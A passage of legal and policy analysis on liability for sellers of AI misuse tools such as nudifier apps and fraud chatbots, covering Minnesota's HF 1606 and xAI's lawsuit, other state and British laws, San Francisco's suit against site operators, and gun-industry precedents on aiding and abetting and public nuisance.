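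A ban on AI misuse tools could similarly block legitimate testing and detection. A bank needs forged passports to test whether its identity checks detect them, and researchers need fake nudes to train software to recognise them. The bugging law allows for such needs by exempting telephone and internet providers in the normal course of their business, along with government agencies and their contractors. A ban on AI tools could likewise exempt testing and detection from the start. The exemption would need conditions, such as a record of who was testing what, to stop sellers from passing off nudifiers as research tools.

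But one drawback of paraphernalia laws does not apply to bans on nudifiers. A drug user who swaps a good glass pipe for a tin can may damage their own lungs, and such bad substitutes were a reason to repeal pipe laws. If a ban forces a nudifier's customer to use a slower tool that makes less convincing pictures, the person in the photograph is probably better off, so bad substitutes are a sign that the ban is working.

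### Which features made the laws enforceable

Prosecutors did best when the definition depended on evidence they could show a jury. The listed items in the drug statute, the displays at The Flipside and the StealthGenie business plan all showed what a product was for, without proof of what the seller was thinking. Prosecutors could also meet the requirement that the seller know how customers generally use the product, because few people who run such a business can plausibly claim not to know. Apps that make fake nudes should be easier to define than drug pipes, because an investigator can test in a minute whether an app removes the clothes from a photograph of a real person, whereas the same glass pipe can hold tobacco or cannabis.

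The courts' power to shut a product down also mattered more than the threat of prison. Neither stalkerware seller went to prison, but StealthGenie went offline before Akbar was arrested, because the government could ask a judge to disable the website directly. Under the drug statute, by contrast, the government seizes the goods after a conviction. A website can move to a new address within days, so an order that arrives after the trial may be useless.

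Paraphernalia laws were rarely enforced, so they were largely symbolic for most sellers. Stalkerware companies likewise advertised openly for years because, as Galperin put it, the authorities had allowed them to act with impunity. A broad definition of paraphernalia could not make up for weak enforcement, and it did some harm by also covering clinics, which obey the law even though head shops often ignore it. The justices in the Flipside case declined to judge whether paraphernalia laws were wise or effective, and legislatures could keep passing them without finding out whether they worked.

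An AI tool is harder to define than a bong, which has a fixed shape, because its seller can supply the model and the add-on file separately. According to the Justice Department, a "device" under the bugging law includes any combination of parts from which someone can readily assemble one, if the parts were designed or intended for that purpose. Under similar wording, a seller who offered a general image model together with an add-on for undressing people would be selling a misuse tool, even if the customer had to combine them.

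## Laws that ban AI tools directly, and the first cases

Paraphernalia laws depend on what a product is mainly for, so the seller of a product with many uses can usually stay outside them. But Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, HF 1606, applies to any service that lets people use it for nudification, even if most of them use it for something else. Governor Tim Walz signed the ban on 7 May 2026, after legislators voted 197 to 1 for it. By the end of July, Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to stop it.

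### Minnesota's ban, clause by clause

The Minnesota House of Representatives' *H. F. No. 1606* (2026) applies to anyone who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service". They must not let a user access, download or use the service to nudify a picture or video, and they must not nudify one on a user's behalf. The second rule covers a seller who receives a photograph over Telegram and sends back the fake without giving the customer any software. Another clause deals with advertising.

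A picture counts as nudified only if it shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show, and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person. This excludes cartoons and crude collages. A person is identifiable if anyone, including that person, can recognise them in the picture, or if personal information appears beside it. A woman whose face is out of the frame may therefore have a claim if her name is in the caption.

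The legislators took their definition of an intimate part from Minnesota's law on sexual assault. Masnick and Moody, in *nudification*, a collection of posts on the technology-policy blog Techdirt, point out that the definition includes the groin, the buttocks and the inner thigh. As a result, a clothes shop may be breaking the law if it lets a customer upload a photograph of herself in trousers and see a realistic picture of herself in a swimsuit.

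The customer's consent would not help the shop, because the ban has no exception for it. One practical reason to leave it out is that an operator can't easily tell whether the person uploading a picture is the person in it, and a site could satisfy a loosely worded exception by making customers tick a box. RAINN, an organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, told legislators about a study in which fewer than half of nudify apps asked about consent.

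Under HF 1606, prosecutors also don't have to prove what the company knew or intended. The federal drug paraphernalia law at least requires proof that the seller knew how customers generally use the goods. Under HF 1606, a company that forbids nudification and blocks nearly every attempt could still owe a penalty for the few that succeed. A court might decide that a company doesn't "allow" what a user does by defeating its safeguards, but the text doesn't settle the point.

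The only exemption is for tools that require the user's technical skill, defined as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" in directing the result. Someone who paints a nude body onto a photograph by hand uses that kind of skill. The skill has to go into making the picture, so a program that is hard to install but makes a fake at the press of a button probably doesn't qualify. Photo-editing software with both a paintbrush and an AI button could still fall under the ban because of the button.

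The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Five uses at the maximum come to $2.5 million. If a court could collect that, it would be enough to drive out the average nudifier in the earlier example, which would take about $2.1 million. The high maximum makes little difference to a seller with few assets, but a thousand uses could cost a large company $500 million. The money goes to a state account for victims of crime, according to *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary by the legislature's research staff.

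Victims can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, including mental suffering, plus punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. They still have to find out which tool made the picture. The law lets Minnesota courts hear the case if either side lives in the state, but the federal constitution bars them from binding a foreign company with no real connection to Minnesota. The law also leaves intact section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

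### Refused twice, then granted in one sentence

xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. It asked for an emergency order two days later. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the sequence of rulings. On 31 July Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order, reasoning that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law.

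On 4 September Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have protected xAI until the end of the case. To get one, a plaintiff generally has to show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer harm money can't repair, and that the public interest and the balance of hardship favour it. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), Frank found that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" and that the public interest favoured the state. Frank did not consider whether xAI was likely to win, so the ruling left the constitutional question open.

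Masnick criticised the idea that a company could lose First Amendment protection by taking three months to sue. Judges often treat any loss of free speech as irreparable, but the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, had recently required separate proof of harm even in speech cases. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the court had also refused in February 2026 to block Minnesota's ban during a lawsuit because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months.

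Frank also declined to suspend the ban during xAI's appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026). The Eighth Circuit suspended it on 2 October in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). The judges may have thought the three-month delay forgivable or doubted that the law is constitutional. An injunction during an appeal usually requires some prospect of success, so the order is mildly encouraging for xAI.

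The appeals court's order may protect only xAI. In MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), Reuters described the order as putting the ban on hold. But according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's July order in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), xAI had asked for protection only for itself. If the injunction is that narrow, Ellison could still enforce the ban against a dedicated nudifier, which would have a much weaker case than xAI.

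### Whether the ban restricts speech

xAI accepts that Minnesota may try to stop people from spreading fake nudes of others without consent. It argues that the ban is overbroad, meaning that it also forbids a great deal of lawful expression. The examples include satire of politicians, images with no nudity, and pictures that people make of themselves. xAI would rather the state relied on its existing law against sharing deepfakes and on the federal Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove intimate images when victims ask.

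The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) mainly argues that the ban regulates what a tool does and not xAI's speech, because the company supplies software and its users make the pictures. The state also argues that xAI can't claim free-speech rights on its users' behalf, because the company forbids them to nudify people and has sued some who did. Under that argument, oddly, a site that welcomed such customers would be better placed to defend their rights than a company that tried to stop them.

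The argument about tools has some support in earlier cases. A federal appeals court upheld the order against DeCSS, the program that unlocked DVDs, because the order concerned what the code did. Courts have said much the same about the federal ban on tools that break copy protection. But those rules apply whatever film is on the disc. Under HF 1606, a court must look at the resulting picture and decide whether it shows an intimate part before it can tell whether anyone broke the law. The state replies that a rule can require someone to look at the content without being aimed at a message.

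How a court resolves that disagreement determines how strictly it will review the ban. If the ban is content-neutral, the court will apply intermediate scrutiny and ask whether it burdens substantially more speech than necessary. If the ban targets content, the court will apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, and the state will have to show that nothing less restrictive would work as well.

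The state said the ban "fully exempts" parody because it covers only images that a reasonable person would take as real. That seems too strong, because the test is whether viewers would believe the body part belongs to the person, and they could believe that while knowing the scene is a joke. A realistic picture of a shirtless politician in a boxing ring might fall within the definition even if nobody believed the match was real. The state's lawyers suggested making such a picture by hand in Photoshop, which the exemption for technical skill would allow.

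They gave a similar answer on consent, that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That is a reasonable reply about nude photographs, but it doesn't work for the swimwear shop's customer, who wants to see herself in clothes she doesn't own. The state defends the law's reach here too, on the ground that the harm lies in showing people in a way they did not choose to present themselves, but the shop's customer did choose it.

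A 2020 decision by Minnesota's supreme court shows what a law more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge might look like. The court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) explains that the judges upheld the law because it was narrow and had clear exemptions, and that they refused to treat such images as a new kind of unprotected speech. The state's brief cites the case as if it had held the images unprotected. HF 1606 does not require sharing or a lack of consent, and it has one exemption.

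The state has a stronger argument about how much of the ban is clearly lawful. Because xAI challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it, it has to show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The First Amendment doesn't protect sexual images of real children or obscene material. The state pointed out that xAI had reported 50,000 suspended accounts and 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing children in 2026, but had given no figure for lawful pictures that the ban would prevent. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota had a stronger case than California because California was restricting political speech. A court had largely blocked California's law, which covered election deepfakes.

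The state also relied on the argument for secondary liability. It quoted the Supreme Court's remark in Grokster that suing the distributor may be the only practical course when a widely shared product has too many wrongdoers to sue individually. It added that more than half of victims don't know who made the images, and that laws against sharing apply only after someone has made the fake. These are good reasons to regulate the tool, but they don't explain why the rule has to cover people who consent.

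A legislature could fix most of the weak points without weakening the ban much. It could limit the definition to nudity and sexual acts, and allow images made with consent if the company has checked that the person asking is the person in the picture. Nudifiers would gain little from that exception because their customers can't provide the consent. It is harder to decide whether to excuse companies that try to prevent abuse and sometimes fail. Excusing them would address xAI's complaint about strict liability, but the attorney general would then have to argue in every case about how good the safeguards were.

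### What Grok changed in Minnesota

The litigation has settled little, but the ban changed a major product almost at once. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesotans for fear of fines (MPR News, 2026). The company says it disabled nudification for users in the state, put local restrictions on its image generator, Grok Imagine, and blocked or otherwise moderated over 10 per cent more image-editing prompts from Minnesotans (Ticong, 2026).

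Nobody had paid a penalty by then, so the threat of one was enough. The rule about sellers' profits and penalties predicts this for a company with a great deal to lose. The state's lawyers noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible litigation losses, partly over Grok's images. Five children have brought a class action in California and two families have sued in Arkansas, so xAI has other reasons to be careful. But those suits don't explain a change confined to one state.

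It is less clear how much abuse the change prevented. xAI's rules already prohibited nudifying real people, and the company says it had "rigorous protections" against it. The figure for the rise in moderation comes from xAI and may include lawful requests, such as those for swimwear. Some users could also have hidden their location. The speed of the change hurt xAI's case because the state could argue that switching off one function would do the company little harm.

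We can infer almost nothing about dedicated nudifiers from the same evidence, because the operator of an anonymous site has no office in Minnesota and may not know the law exists.

### Laws aimed at purpose-built tools

Other legislatures have kept closer to the paraphernalia model, banning tools according to what their makers built them to do. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a child abuse image generator, defined as something made or adapted for creating such images. The addition of possession is important because police can act against someone who has the software without finding a sale. The Act also includes an offence covering generators of intimate images.

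In the United States, Tennessee made it a felony in 2025 to possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-generated child abuse material. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. California's AB 621, also passed in 2025, covers services whose primary purpose is making sexual deepfakes and extends to suppliers that keep them running.

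| Law | Object | Mental state | What it leaves out | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Any service that realistically nudifies an identifiable person | None stated | Tools that need the user's technical skill | Up to $500,000 per access, download or use; victims' damages |
| Britain, child abuse image generators | Anything made or adapted for creating such images | The purpose is part of the definition | General tools; testing that the government authorises | Up to five years in prison |
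| Tennessee | Software specifically designed to create AI child abuse material | Knowledge | General tools | Felony conviction |
| Texas | AI systems for child abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes | Sole intent to produce them | General tools that someone else misuses | Up to $200,000 per violation |
| California AB 621 | Sexual deepfakes, and services made mainly to create them | Actual or expected knowledge that the person did not consent | Images made with consent; matters of public concern | Damages to victims; civil penalties of up to $75,000 per violation |

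The wording of the purpose test can decide whether such a law works. The maker of a nudifier in Texas could add a background remover and a face-swap function, then argue that fake nudes were not the tool's only purpose. A jury might not believe this, but the prosecutor would have to answer it. California's "primary purpose" wording closes most of that loophole. Britain's "made or adapted" goes a little further, because it also covers someone who trains a general image model on child abuse images.

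The purpose-based laws would do little about Grok. Minnesota's broader law would cover it, which gave xAI a reason to challenge the law, and xAI had the money to do so. If the legislature had banned only services made mainly to nudify people, the likely defendants would have been anonymous operators, who rarely bring constitutional challenges. That narrower ban might have stayed in force, but it would have left Grok, the most heavily used tool, to other laws.

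In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to add nudifiers to the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, with an exception for systems whose safeguards effectively prevent such images. In May its negotiators agreed on a ban with the member states. Such an exception gives makers of general tools a reason to invest in filters. Minnesota's text doesn't, because a company faces the same maximum penalty for one failure whether its filter stops most attempts or none. The drawback of the exception is a long argument over what counts as effective, much like the one over safer designs in copyright law.

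The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 163 of the 181 nudifier sites it checked were open to visitors from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026. This gives Britain a baseline for measuring the effect of its new offences. Repeating the check in a year would show how many sites had closed or blocked British users, but not how many users were getting around the block.

### San Francisco's suit against the operators

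The longest-running case against nudifier operators was brought under California's Unfair Competition Law rather than a ban on the tools. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, filed it in August 2024 on behalf of the people of California against the owners of 16 of the most visited sites, which had received 200 million visits in the first six months of that year. The law lets public lawyers act against a business for breaking other laws, in this case those on deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child abuse images.

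Intent was easy to argue because the sites advertised their purpose. One asked customers why they would waste time taking a woman on dates when they could use the site to get her nudes. Lawyers still warned that the case might lead to First Amendment challenges, according to Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). Such a defence is harder for a site with that slogan than for a general image tool.

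Chiu's office identified several of the sites' owners only in an amended complaint in March 2025, which also added sites. The named defendants included individuals and companies with Estonian legal forms. In May 2025 a court approved the first settlement, with the company Briver, which the city accused of running two nudifiers. Briver paid $100,000 and accepted a permanent order that bars the company and its owners from running any such site (San Francisco City Attorney's Office, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025).

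The order matters more than the penalty, at least while the owners stay within reach of an American court. If Briver's two sites earned the average revenue in the earlier example, the penalty was about six weeks' income. They were among the busiest in the trade, so they probably earned more.

By February 2026 the city had sued over 22 sites. Chiu told Mantzarlis that the city had served papers on eight defendants. It was still trying to serve another, Gaofan Xu. A second defendant, Richard Tang, had settled, and the city expected to win by default against at least three companies, Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs. Eleven of the sites had closed, "at least in California".

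If a defendant never answers a lawsuit, the plaintiff can win a default judgment, which can be useful even when the defendant is abroad. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the city could use one to obtain orders affecting the firms that register domain names, host sites and process payments. Those orders could close a site even if its owner never appears in court. Some domain registrars helped the city take sites down during its investigation without waiting for an order.

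Ten sites had closed by June 2025, and only one more closed in the next eight months. The easiest sites to close probably went first, with help from cooperative registrars, leaving operators who were better hidden or had moved. In July 2026 the city turned to the app stores and sent Apple and Google letters about 13 apps, according to Tate (2026), in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*.

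### Did total traffic fall?

The 16 original sites averaged about 33 million visits a month in early 2024. In May 2025, when most of the eventual closures were complete or nearly complete, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted almost 21 million monthly visits across 31 sites. That drop makes the lawsuit look successful, but the ten busiest sites on the Institute's later list received about 54 million visits a month, which makes it look ineffective.

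Neither conclusion is safe, because the lists of sites differ. The counts also differ by more than 30 million visits a month, which is much larger than the lawsuit's likely effect. If the closed sites had received half of the original 33 million visits, and two-thirds of those visitors had moved to other sites, as happened after the German raid on kino.to, the total would have fallen by between 5 and 6 million visits a month.

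ClothOff's growth during 2025 is consistent with users moving to it from services that had closed, but better pictures or more advertising could equally explain it. Lakatos and Mantzarlis judged in July 2025 that the trade as a whole had adapted to closures and proved "remarkably resilient".

California offers a better test, because some of the sites may have blocked only Californians. Researchers could compare Californians' visits to all nudifier sites with visits from other states, before and after each closure. If Californians moved to other sites, the state's total would keep pace with the rest of the country. A lasting drop relative to other states would be the first good evidence that suing operators reduces use, although the comparison would miss people who moved to Telegram bots or phone apps.

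## Aiding and abetting, nuisance and the firearms cases

Minnesota has a statute that makes sellers liable. Where no such statute exists, victims and prosecutors must rely on older rules against helping someone else do wrong. American lawyers have tested those rules extensively in cases about guns, a lawful product that criminals often misuse, and researchers have measured how a few of those cases affected the gun supply.

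### Knowing and substantial help

Aiding and abetting means knowingly giving another person substantial help in committing a wrong. In a civil case, the helper can owe the victim as much as the direct wrongdoer does. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a burglar killed a man during a break-in. The appeals court also held the burglar's live-in partner liable, even though she was not at the scene, because she had kept the accounts for the stolen goods.

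Congress told courts to follow that decision's framework when it let victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The Supreme Court applied the provision in Twitter v. Taamneh. As Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) explains, an ISIS member had killed a man named Alassaf at the Reina nightclub in Turkey, and his family sued social-media companies. ISIS supporters used the companies' services to recruit and raise money, and the family argued that the companies knew this and did too little to stop it.

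The justices unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. Courts must weigh knowledge and help together, so weak proof of one calls for strong proof of the other. The companies knew in general that ISIS used their services, but they treated its supporters like a billion other users. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court worried that a looser test would make "ordinary merchants" liable for any misuse of their goods, however remote their connection to the wrongdoer. Justice Jackson wrote separately to stress the ruling's limits.

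### When a seller joins in

Criminal aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act that furthers the crime and an intention to make the crime easier. Justice Kagan restated this rule in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court's unanimous ruling against Mexico's attempt to sue American gunmakers. She wrote that a plaintiff normally has to identify particular crimes that the defendant helped. A plaintiff who alleges help with a whole category of crime must prove that the help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to prevent a crime rarely counts as aiding it unless some other law imposes a duty to act.

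Kagan's example of a seller who went too far was Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor, John Tate, in the years before a 1943 ruling. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, or 300 to 360 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him special discounts on the biggest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The quantity showed that the pharmacy knew what Tate was doing, and the discounts and sales pressure showed that it had joined in.

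Prosecutors looked for the same things in the case against Backpage, the classified-ads site whose staff rewrote prostitution ads. According to Just Security's account of the indictment, Backpage pursued the prostitution market after its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section, much as StreamCast had planned to attract Napster's users. It also capped the number of child-exploitation reports it sent to the national centre that receives them. FedEx shipped for illegal pharmacies on the same terms it offered everyone and had done nothing comparable.

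The FedEx case also shows that a supplier with assets may pay to settle allegations that would have failed in court. UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million, while FedEx went to trial and prosecutors dropped the charges.

### The 2005 Act and Mexico's lawsuit

Around 2000, American cities began suing gunmakers over the cost of gun crime. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005. The Act bars civil suits against gun makers and sellers over harm from someone's criminal misuse of a gun, and required courts to dismiss such cases already under way. Even a suit over a defective design fails if someone fired the gun while deliberately committing a crime, because the Act treats the crime as the only legal cause of the injury.

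The most important exception covers a maker or seller that "knowingly violated a State or Federal statute applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm. Helping someone else break a gun law can count as a violation. The Act's example is a dealer who helps a customer lie on a purchase record.

Mexico tried to use this exception in 2021, when it sued seven American manufacturers. The country has a single gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, but its government says up to 90 per cent of the guns found at its crime scenes came from the United States. Mexico argued that the manufacturers were accomplices of American dealers who sold illegally to traffickers. It alleged that the companies knew which dealers these were and kept supplying them, and that they refused to restrict bulk sales or sales from dealers'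 homes. It also alleged that they designed guns for the cartels, such as a Colt pistol with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata on it.

Kagan accepted that some dealers sell to traffickers and that the manufacturers know it. But the manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not named a single rogue dealer or explained how a company two steps up the chain would identify one. Mexico's best evidence was a newspaper list of the 12 dealers whose guns turned up most often at Mexican crime scenes, and the newspaper had warned that high sales or location might explain the ranking. Kagan treated the manufacturers' decision not to police the dealers as a failure to act. The guns with Mexican themes might appeal to cartels, but also to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans.

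Mexico's case might have failed even with better evidence about the dealers. Kagan wrote that it was "far from clear" that selling to a known rogue dealer could on its own count as aiding and abetting, because Mexico said the companies treated rogue and honest dealers alike. By that reasoning, an AI company that knowingly keeps serving a fraudster might not be an accomplice either, if it gives the fraudster no special treatment.

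### How states used the exception

New York City sued gun manufacturers and wholesalers in 2000 for causing a public nuisance, a condition that endangers public health or safety. Kravitz's law review note traces the doctrine to medieval common law. The doctrine suits harms with many small causes, because a city can ask a court to order an end to the condition without proving which gun injured which person. A federal appeals court ended the city's suit in 2008 because New York's nuisance statute didn't fall within the exception for laws on selling and marketing guns. The statute was general, and no court had applied it to gun suppliers in this way.

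The state legislature then passed a nuisance law specifically for guns. The Second Circuit's *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025) quotes its two main provisions. Gun companies must not "knowingly or recklessly" endanger the public through unlawful or unreasonable conduct in selling or marketing guns. They must also use "reasonable controls and procedures" to prevent the unlawful sale, possession and use of guns in New York. The second provision creates the duty to act that was missing in *Taamneh* and in Mexico's case, so a gun company that does nothing to supervise its supply chain now breaks the law.

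A trade association and fourteen of its members challenged the law before anyone had enforced it against them, and lost in July 2025. They had to show that it could never be validly enforced, and the appeals court held that it fits the exception in the 2005 Act. Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined on 15 June 2026 to hear the case. Giffords, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, counts ten states with similar laws.

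The exception requires a knowing violation, so a company that was only reckless may still be able to rely on the 2005 Act, whatever New York's law provides. Justice Thomas also suggested, in a separate opinion in the Mexico case, that the exception may apply only after a court has already found the defendant guilty of the violation or liable for it. If other justices agreed, victims would have to wait for a separate case to end before suing.

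After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Remington rifle, relatives of nine victims sued the company over its advertising of the weapon. The state's highest court let them use the exception by relying on a general law against unfair trade practices, although the federal court in New York had rejected a general nuisance law. The case settled in February 2022 for $73 million. Remington was bankrupt, and its insurers paid money that the families would not have recovered from the company alone.

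It is too early to measure the new laws' effects. Plaintiffs have used New York's law against sellers of "ghost guns", which people assemble at home from parts without serial numbers, and on behalf of survivors of a mass shooting in Buffalo, according to Everytown Law's *United States Supreme Court Denies Cert in NSSF v. James*. Chicago has sued Glock over pistols that a small add-on part can turn into machine guns. The City of Chicago's *Motion for Leave to File Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) compared the Illinois law behind that suit with New York's. Of these cases, the Glock suit is the closest to a dispute over a general image model, because Glock sells a lawful product and other people supply the part that makes it illegal.

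### Stings in Chicago, Detroit and Gary

The clearest evidence that legal action reduced a supply comes from gun shops. In November 1998, Chicago police sent undercover officers to buy guns, and many of the dozen dealers whose guns most often turned up in crimes made blatantly illegal sales to them. Webster (2003) reported that federal agents followed up and prosecutors charged several of the dealers. The city also sued dealers, and Detroit and Gary, Indiana, took similar action.

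In *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (2006), Webster and colleagues counted guns that police recovered in crimes within a year of a shop selling them. Such a short gap suggests that the buyer, or someone the buyer was shopping for, wanted the gun for crime. Using an interrupted time series, the researchers tracked the counts before and after the stings to look for a change that the earlier trend would not explain, and they did the same for cities that had no stings.

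The number of new crime guns in Chicago fell abruptly by 46.4 per cent, with a plausible range of 30.5 to 58.6 per cent. In Detroit the number fell gradually, which is harder to attribute to the stings because many other things could cause a slow decline. Gary had no significant change. The comparison cities had no change that coincided with the stings, so a national fall in crime is unlikely to explain the drop in Chicago.

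Johns Hopkins, where Webster worked, later gave a different figure for the same campaign, a 62 per cent fall in new crime guns from Illinois dealers. If both figures are right and those dealers had been supplying about three-quarters of Chicago's new crime guns, the supply from other states stayed the same. If the Illinois share was higher, supply from other states must have risen, which would be a sign of displacement, and if it was lower, that supply must have fallen too.

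Policing is the most obvious rival explanation. Duke Today (2007), reporting on interviews with Chicago gang members and other residents, noted that the city's police had long given priority to seizing illegal guns. That policy would not produce a sudden drop in one month, but a change in how officers searched people or traced guns could, because the study counts only the guns police found. A fall in new guns also does not prove that there were fewer shootings, since criminals could have kept using old ones. The researchers also could not separate the effect of the stings from that of the lawsuits and the publicity, because all three came at about the same time.

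The same interviews suggest why the lost supply did not quickly return. Drug dealers already had customers and a distribution network, but they had little interest in selling guns because profits were small and a severe police reaction was likely. Interviews with people arrested in 22 other cities generally supported this. In German film piracy, by contrast, new sites replaced kino.to within weeks.

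Home-made guns later gave criminals another option. The number of ghost guns that police recovered in crimes rose by nearly 1,100 per cent between 2017 and 2021, according to Vital City's *How Criminals Get Their Guns*. New York's law dates from July 2021, so those figures end too early to show whether suits under it worked. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* found home-made guns especially common in San Francisco and reports that selling firearms is prohibited there. This is consistent with buyers switching to home-made guns when they can't use ordinary shops, though the city may differ from others in many ways.

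### Why dealers were better targets than manufacturers

Webster found that about 1 per cent of licensed dealers sell most of the guns that police recover in crimes. A few lawsuits can therefore cover much of the problem. *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices* (Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli, 2006) reports that a single Milwaukee shop sold more than half of the guns that police took from criminals soon after retail sale. In May 1999 the shop stopped selling the small, cheap handguns that criminals favoured. Johns Hopkins describes one dealer whose reforms cut its supply of new crime guns by 70 per cent. The same fall at a shop with the Milwaukee store's share would reduce the city's supply by at least 35 per cent, if the buyers did not go elsewhere.

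Dealers are also much easier to prove a case against. An undercover officer can record a shopkeeper agreeing to an illegal sale, which gives prosecutors the evidence of a specific crime and of the seller's knowledge that Mexico's lawyers lacked. Dealers can't easily move, because selling guns as a business requires a federal licence and normally a shop, and a dealer who loses both is out of the trade. A sting therefore raises the chance of a sanction from almost nothing to near certainty for a handful of sellers, all of whom have a business to lose.

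But the comparison with manufacturers is an unfair test, because Congress stopped most of the suits against them before any court could order a change. Kravitz notes that in a 2003 case, a federal judge concluded that manufacturers and distributors could use police traces of crime guns to substantially reduce the number of guns reaching the illegal market. The NAACP, the civil-rights group that brought the case, still lost. Manufacturers might have had more influence than any police force if a law had made them use it. Suing them did lead to a statute that protects the whole industry, including dealers.

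The nudifier market is concentrated too, and an investigator could test the ten busiest services in an afternoon. But closing one has a less lasting effect than closing a gun shop, because its operator needs no licence and can reopen under another name. Sellers of fraud tools can do the same. Stings would work best against those who can't easily change their identity, including affiliates, the "dealers" who lend their payment accounts, and small companies with real directors.

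### What a fraud chatbot's seller must know

If a seller offers a chatbot for $60 a month on a forum where people trade stolen card numbers, and the advertisement promises convincing fake messages from banks, the seller's purpose is clear and few courts would hesitate to find liability. The case is harder if the seller advertises an "unrestricted writing assistant" on the same forum and never mentions fraud. Under Taamneh, knowing that some customers are criminals would not be enough. A prosecutor would have to show that the seller did something aimed at helping them commit crimes.

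The seller's usage logs, which record what each customer asked for and received, can prove several parts of the case. If anyone at the company looked at them, they can be evidence of what the seller knew about an individual customer. They can link a message to a person who lost money, which identifies a specific wrong. They can also establish what share of the service's use was fraudulent. If nine in ten customers were impersonating banks, the seller could hardly describe the chatbot as a general tool.

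Logs alone, though, show only that the seller could have known and kept selling. The pharmacy's conviction depended on what it did for Tate. Suppose the chatbot's typical customer asks for 20 letters a month and one customer asks for 6,000, all in a bank's name. The case looks very much like Direct Sales if the seller offers that customer a bulk rate or explains how to rewrite the letters so that spam filters miss them, and more like FedEx if the seller charges the usual price and gives no help.

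A seller might respond by keeping no logs, which removes evidence. Many lawful services also delete records quickly to protect customers' privacy. But prosecutors can prove knowledge through willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. A jury could treat a promise of "no logs" to the customers of a stolen-card forum as an advertisement to people who fear the police.

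Logs can also turn a company's own investigations into evidence against it. A company that flags 10,000 suspicious accounts and closes 9,000 of them has a list of 1,000 customers it suspected and kept, while a company that never looked has no list. The rulings in Taamneh and Mexico's case limit this danger, because keeping a suspected customer on ordinary terms is rarely aiding and abetting. The list could matter a great deal in other kinds of claim, which do not require intent.

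The Justice Department has said something similar about criminal cases. In August 2025 a senior official, Matthew Galeotti, told an audience of technology companies that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was talking about digital currencies but described the law as technology neutral, as Just Security reports. This reassures developers of general models but doesn't help the seller on the card forum, whose choice of customers is evidence of intent.

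### Negligence and the model developer

A company that builds a general AI model resembles a gun manufacturer in some ways. It makes a lawful product for millions of people, a few of whom misuse it, and it often sells through other businesses that build the model into their own apps. But a gunmaker loses track of a gun once it reaches a distributor. A developer that hosts its own model can cut off a customer in seconds, which makes it more like a retail gun dealer. A developer that lets people download its model is in the manufacturer's position, or even further removed from the user, because it may not know who has a copy.

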